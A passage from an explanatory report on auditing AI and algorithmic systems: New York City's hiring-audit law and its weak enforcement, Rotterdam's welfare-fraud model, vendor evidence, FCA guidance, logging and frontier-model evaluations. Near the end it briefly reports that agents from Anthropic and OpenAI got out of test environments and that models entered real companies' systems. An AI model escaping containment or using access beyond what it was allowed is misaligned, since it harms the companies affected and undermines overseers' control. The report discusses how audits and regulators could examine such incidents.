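For that study, 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. A missing report doesn't prove a breach, because the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human decision-making, and the employer judges whether its tool does. The NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024) reports that Metcalf, one of the researchers, told a newspaper this gives employers "almost unlimited discretion". Ben Fichter, whose firm has audited a few dozen vendors, said in the same coverage that many employers avoid the law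 by pointing out that a human still has a say.

Nearly all the audits the students found reported ratios above 0.8. These audits may not be representative, because an employer whose tool scores 0.6 can decide that the law doesn't apply to it and publish nothing. Gerchick (2025) later collected every public audit up to early November 2024, 44 reports covering 116 audits, and found them for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

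DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the State Comptroller then audited the city department that enforces the law, and concluded in December 2025 that its enforcement was "ineffective". According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the city reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found 17 potential cases among the same companies. It also reports that the city had received two complaints in two years, and that only three of the 12 test calls the auditors made to check how it handled complaints reached the right place.

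Relying on complaints was unlikely to work, because candidates can't complain about a tool they don't know about. According to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the city had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their AI nor posted an audit. The city has agreed to most of the recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The city has a similar gap in its own offices. Another state audit, reported by City & State in August (2026), found that the city relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use.

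### Rotterdam: reporters with the model itself

The Dutch city of Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to choose which welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. Constantaras, Geiger and colleagues (2023) examined the model in *Inside the Suspicion Machine*, a joint investigation by WIRED and the newsroom Lighthouse Reports. They obtained the model through freedom-of-information requests and also got the data behind it, which the city had released by accident.

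The model used 315 inputs, including age, gender, command of Dutch and caseworkers' subjective impressions. The reporters could change one characteristic of a person, run the model again and compare the scores. They found that being a woman, being a parent or speaking poor Dutch could raise someone's score. They also reported that the model performed little better than choosing people at random.

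Much of this needed only the ability to run the model. But because the reporters had the file, nobody could limit the number of queries, see what they were testing or replace the model halfway through. The training data let them compare scores across groups of real people as well as imaginary ones.

The Rotterdam investigation was roughly the reverse of the Apple Card one, in which the regulator had the outcomes and didn't need to examine how the model worked. The reporters could show how the Rotterdam model scored people, but a score only selected someone for investigation. They couldn't tell from the model what the investigators did next, or how many people lost benefits they were entitled to. The city had stopped using the model in 2021, after its own audit office criticised it, so the people it had flagged couldn't use the reporters' findings at the time.

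### One engineer's account of a failed audit

Pathak (2026), in *TRACE*, describes an audit of a fraud model that handled 50,000 transactions a day with 98.46% accuracy. The company had both SHAP and LIME installed. Auditors asked why the model had denied one particular transaction. According to Pathak, the company couldn't explain that decision, or 23% of the model's decisions overall, to the required standard.

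This is Pathak's own account of an unnamed company and unnamed auditors, and its figures are inconsistent. Pathak sets the acceptable limit at 25%, so 23% would have passed. The share supposedly rose by 0.8 percentage points a week, which would add about 42 points over the year. A straight line with that slope would have to start at −15% to reach 25% in week 50, as in Pathak's forecast, but a share of decisions can't be negative.

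The measure is also doubtful, because an explanation could score well on all three of its components and still be unfaithful to the model. Half the weight goes to how much of the prediction the top SHAP features account for, and the rest goes to whether SHAP and LIME agree and whether explanations of similar decisions stay the same over time.

Any lender should still expect the auditors' question, but can't answer it using SHAP if nobody saved the inputs or the baseline. Pathak is also right that somebody should track over time how many decisions the company can explain. A lender could do this more simply by drawing 50 refusal letters each month and counting how many of the stated reasons come out the same on a rerun.

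### Vendors hold the evidence

A lender's auditor asks the lender for the model's training data, and the lender asks the vendor, which may have built part of its product on a language model it rents from another company. Each company holds part of the evidence and has contracts only with the companies it deals with directly. UK firms' reported reliance on vendor assurance suggests that many do not seek evidence beyond their own vendor.

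The FCA has begun to publish its observations of firms. Its *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, collects examples of good practice and areas for improvement from its supervision, its contact with industry and its AI Lab, where firms try out systems. According to a Latham & Watkins analysis, LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), the examples concern the treatment of consumers (especially vulnerable ones), governance and accountability, and operational resilience. They add no AI-specific rules and are meant to help firms apply the existing ones.

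One of the FCA's concerns is that firms rely too heavily on AI suppliers, as O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*. MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* adds that firms find it a "challenge" to assess whether a supplier's AI fits their own risk frameworks. Our lender would be over-reliant if it accepted the vendor's statement that the model suits self-employed applicants without comparing the scores with its own repayment records.

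Examples like these help a firm recognise its own bad habits, but they don't show how common those habits are or what the regulator would find unacceptable. BCLP lawyer David Rundle (2026) complains that they give little indication of what the FCA expects. His complaint has some merit, because firms had said they struggled to apply the existing rules to AI, and a parliamentary committee had asked for comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of the year. Latham & Watkins expects closer supervision, so it advises firms to compare each use of AI with the examples and have evidence ready.

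A small lender may lack the bargaining power to write its auditors' access into the contract, which is a good argument for regulators or groups of lenders to ask for that access on behalf of many customers at once.

### Trade secrets

Vendors fear that auditors will leak their models or methods. Casper and colleagues describe several ways to reduce the risk:

- The auditor sends analyses to the developer's servers, which run them on the real model without letting anyone copy its parameters.
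- The auditor designs tests on a mock model and data, and the developer then runs them on the real ones.
- The auditor works at the developer's offices in a secure room. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear sites on similar terms.
- Contracts and professional rules punish leaks and conflicts of interest, as they do in financial auditing.

Remote access needs care because some outputs that seem harmless would let an auditor reconstruct the model's parameters. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a process in which developers can object to a request and someone else decides whether to grant it. They also point out that developers already trust employees with the same secrets, even though rivals regularly try to hire those employees.

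Because these arrangements are available, secrecy is a good reason to control how an auditor sees the evidence, but seldom to withhold it. What the auditor may publish afterwards is a separate and harder question.

### Updates, logs and reruns

An audit describes the version the auditor tested. If the vendor updates its model every month and the lender commissions an audit once a year, the audited version is in use for about a month. The lender can't repeat a full audit every month, but it can keep a fixed set of a few hundred old applications, run them through each new version and call the auditor back if many decisions change. A digital fingerprint of the model file, recorded during the audit, would show whether the model had changed. It wouldn't reveal a change in the bureau's feed or the cut-off, so the lender has to record those separately.

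Missing logs are an even bigger problem because nobody can recreate them later. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) report in *Can AI be Auditable?* that developers often treat documentation as optional and time-consuming, and that poor logging is a significant obstacle to audits. Even if a lender keeps its logs for the AI Act's six-month minimum, an auditor who arrives for the annual audit in December could find none from before June.

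An auditor with the complete log sometimes still can't reproduce the output. A scoring model normally gives the same score for the same inputs, so a different result points to a changed file or a missing input. A language model's answer can vary between runs of the same file, so the auditor has to estimate how often it refuses. Twenty reruns give a margin of error of up to 22 percentage points, and four hundred would reduce that to about 5.

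This all assumes that the auditor can still run the old model. METR couldn't after the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had cut off access to it. That is reasonable for a dangerous model, but it should be possible to restore access for an investigation, with security controls in place.

### Who is competent, and who pays

AI auditors have few agreed tools or measures. Verma and colleagues contrast this with financial and healthcare auditing, where such standards are well established. Without them, two competent auditors can test different things and both report that the system passed. Casper and colleagues want every audit to state the auditor's access and methods, which would at least let readers see that the tests differed.

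The work also requires specialists in regressions, consumer law, and the daily work of the lender's reviewers. New York City's department had the legal power to enforce the city's hiring law but still missed most of what the state's auditors found.

Internal auditors know the organisation best, but Verma and colleagues note that outsiders don't regard them as independent and rarely see their results. External auditors look more independent, but under New York City's law the employer commissions the audit, so an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. Financial auditing has the same problem. The United States responded with common standards, a board that oversees auditors, and enforced conflict-of-interest rules. AI auditing could adopt all of these, though financial scandals suggest that they reduce the problem without removing it.

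### Frontier developers

The companies that build the most advanced models have voluntarily given some evaluators access. In November 2026 METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which drew on the company's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

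Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it. Readers therefore have to decide how far to trust METR's conclusion without seeing most of the best evidence for it. The access was still useful, because METR also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, which outsiders could hardly have established from the report alone. A second evaluator or a government body could read the redacted pages and say whether they support the estimate, without publishing them.

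Voluntary access depends on the company's continued goodwill, but two laws now go further. One of them will make Illinois the first American state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Updates will be an acute problem for an annual audit of a company that releases several models a year, so the audit's usefulness will depend largely on whether auditors examine the company's procedures, its latest model or both.

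Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. Article 92 of the AI Act lets it request access through programming interfaces or other technical means, including source code. This could give the Commission white-box access, which no outside auditor has by right.

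The Commission has yet to publish the results of any such evaluation. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after their agents got out of test environments. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers that kind of testing. If they are right, the Commission could inspect a model that customers use but not the experiments in which the most serious incidents so far have happened.

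### Can tests and controls replace explanation?

The Apple Card case is the best argument that auditors can assess a system without explaining how it works. The public worried that the model was a black box, but the regulator answered the question about discrimination by comparing outcomes. Bordt and colleagues' argument for direct testing supports the same conclusion, and Verma and colleagues define auditability as the capacity for independent assessment, whether or not the system is explainable. An auditor doesn't need to understand Shapley values to check that the lender logs its cut-offs, notices when the bureau's feed fails and gives reviewers enough time.

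Outcome tests are often the right place for a regulator with limited staff to start. They cover thousands of people at once, and it is hard to pass them just by giving a persuasive explanation. They also catch faults outside the model that an explanation of the model would miss, such as a data feed that goes down every Sunday.

Statistical tests of outcomes work badly for individual cases. Suppose a lender refuses an applicant whose file still lists a debt she paid off in March. She could belong to a group that the lender treats fairly on average, and a regression on 400,000 people won't reveal the error in her file. If the refusal letter names the debt, she can find the error in a minute. To test whether the letter's explanation is true, an auditor has to remove the debt from her file and see whether the system still refuses her.

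Testing can also miss rare failures. If the true rate of serious errors were 1 in 1,000, an auditor who tested 3,000 randomly chosen applications would still have about a 5% chance of finding none (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At that rate, a lender with 100,000 applicants a year would make serious errors on about 100 of them. An auditor who knows how the model works can look where errors are likely, for instance in applications with blank postcodes, and may need to test only a few dozen cases.

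A model can also pass an outcome test for a reason that will stop being true. The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk would have done well on past records, because intensive treatment had kept those patients alive. If doctors had used its scores to decide who needed that treatment, asthma patients would have lost it and the scores would no longer have been right. Doctors couldn't have learned this from the records alone. Somebody had to see that the model treated asthma as lowering a patient's risk, and know enough about hospitals to ask why.

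A control can also fail by being in place but not working. New York City's hiring law had an enforcement department, a complaints line and a system of annual audits, and a checklist would have recorded all three as present. The Comptroller's staff learned how poorly they worked by repeating the department's reviews and calling the complaints line. At the lender, an auditor could similarly add a few plainly wrong refusals to the reviewer's queue without telling him, and count how many he overturns.

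After an incident, people usually know only the outcome. Anthropic already knew, without running a test, that its models had entered real companies' systems. It needed to know why, so that it could judge whether clearer warnings would prevent the next incident.
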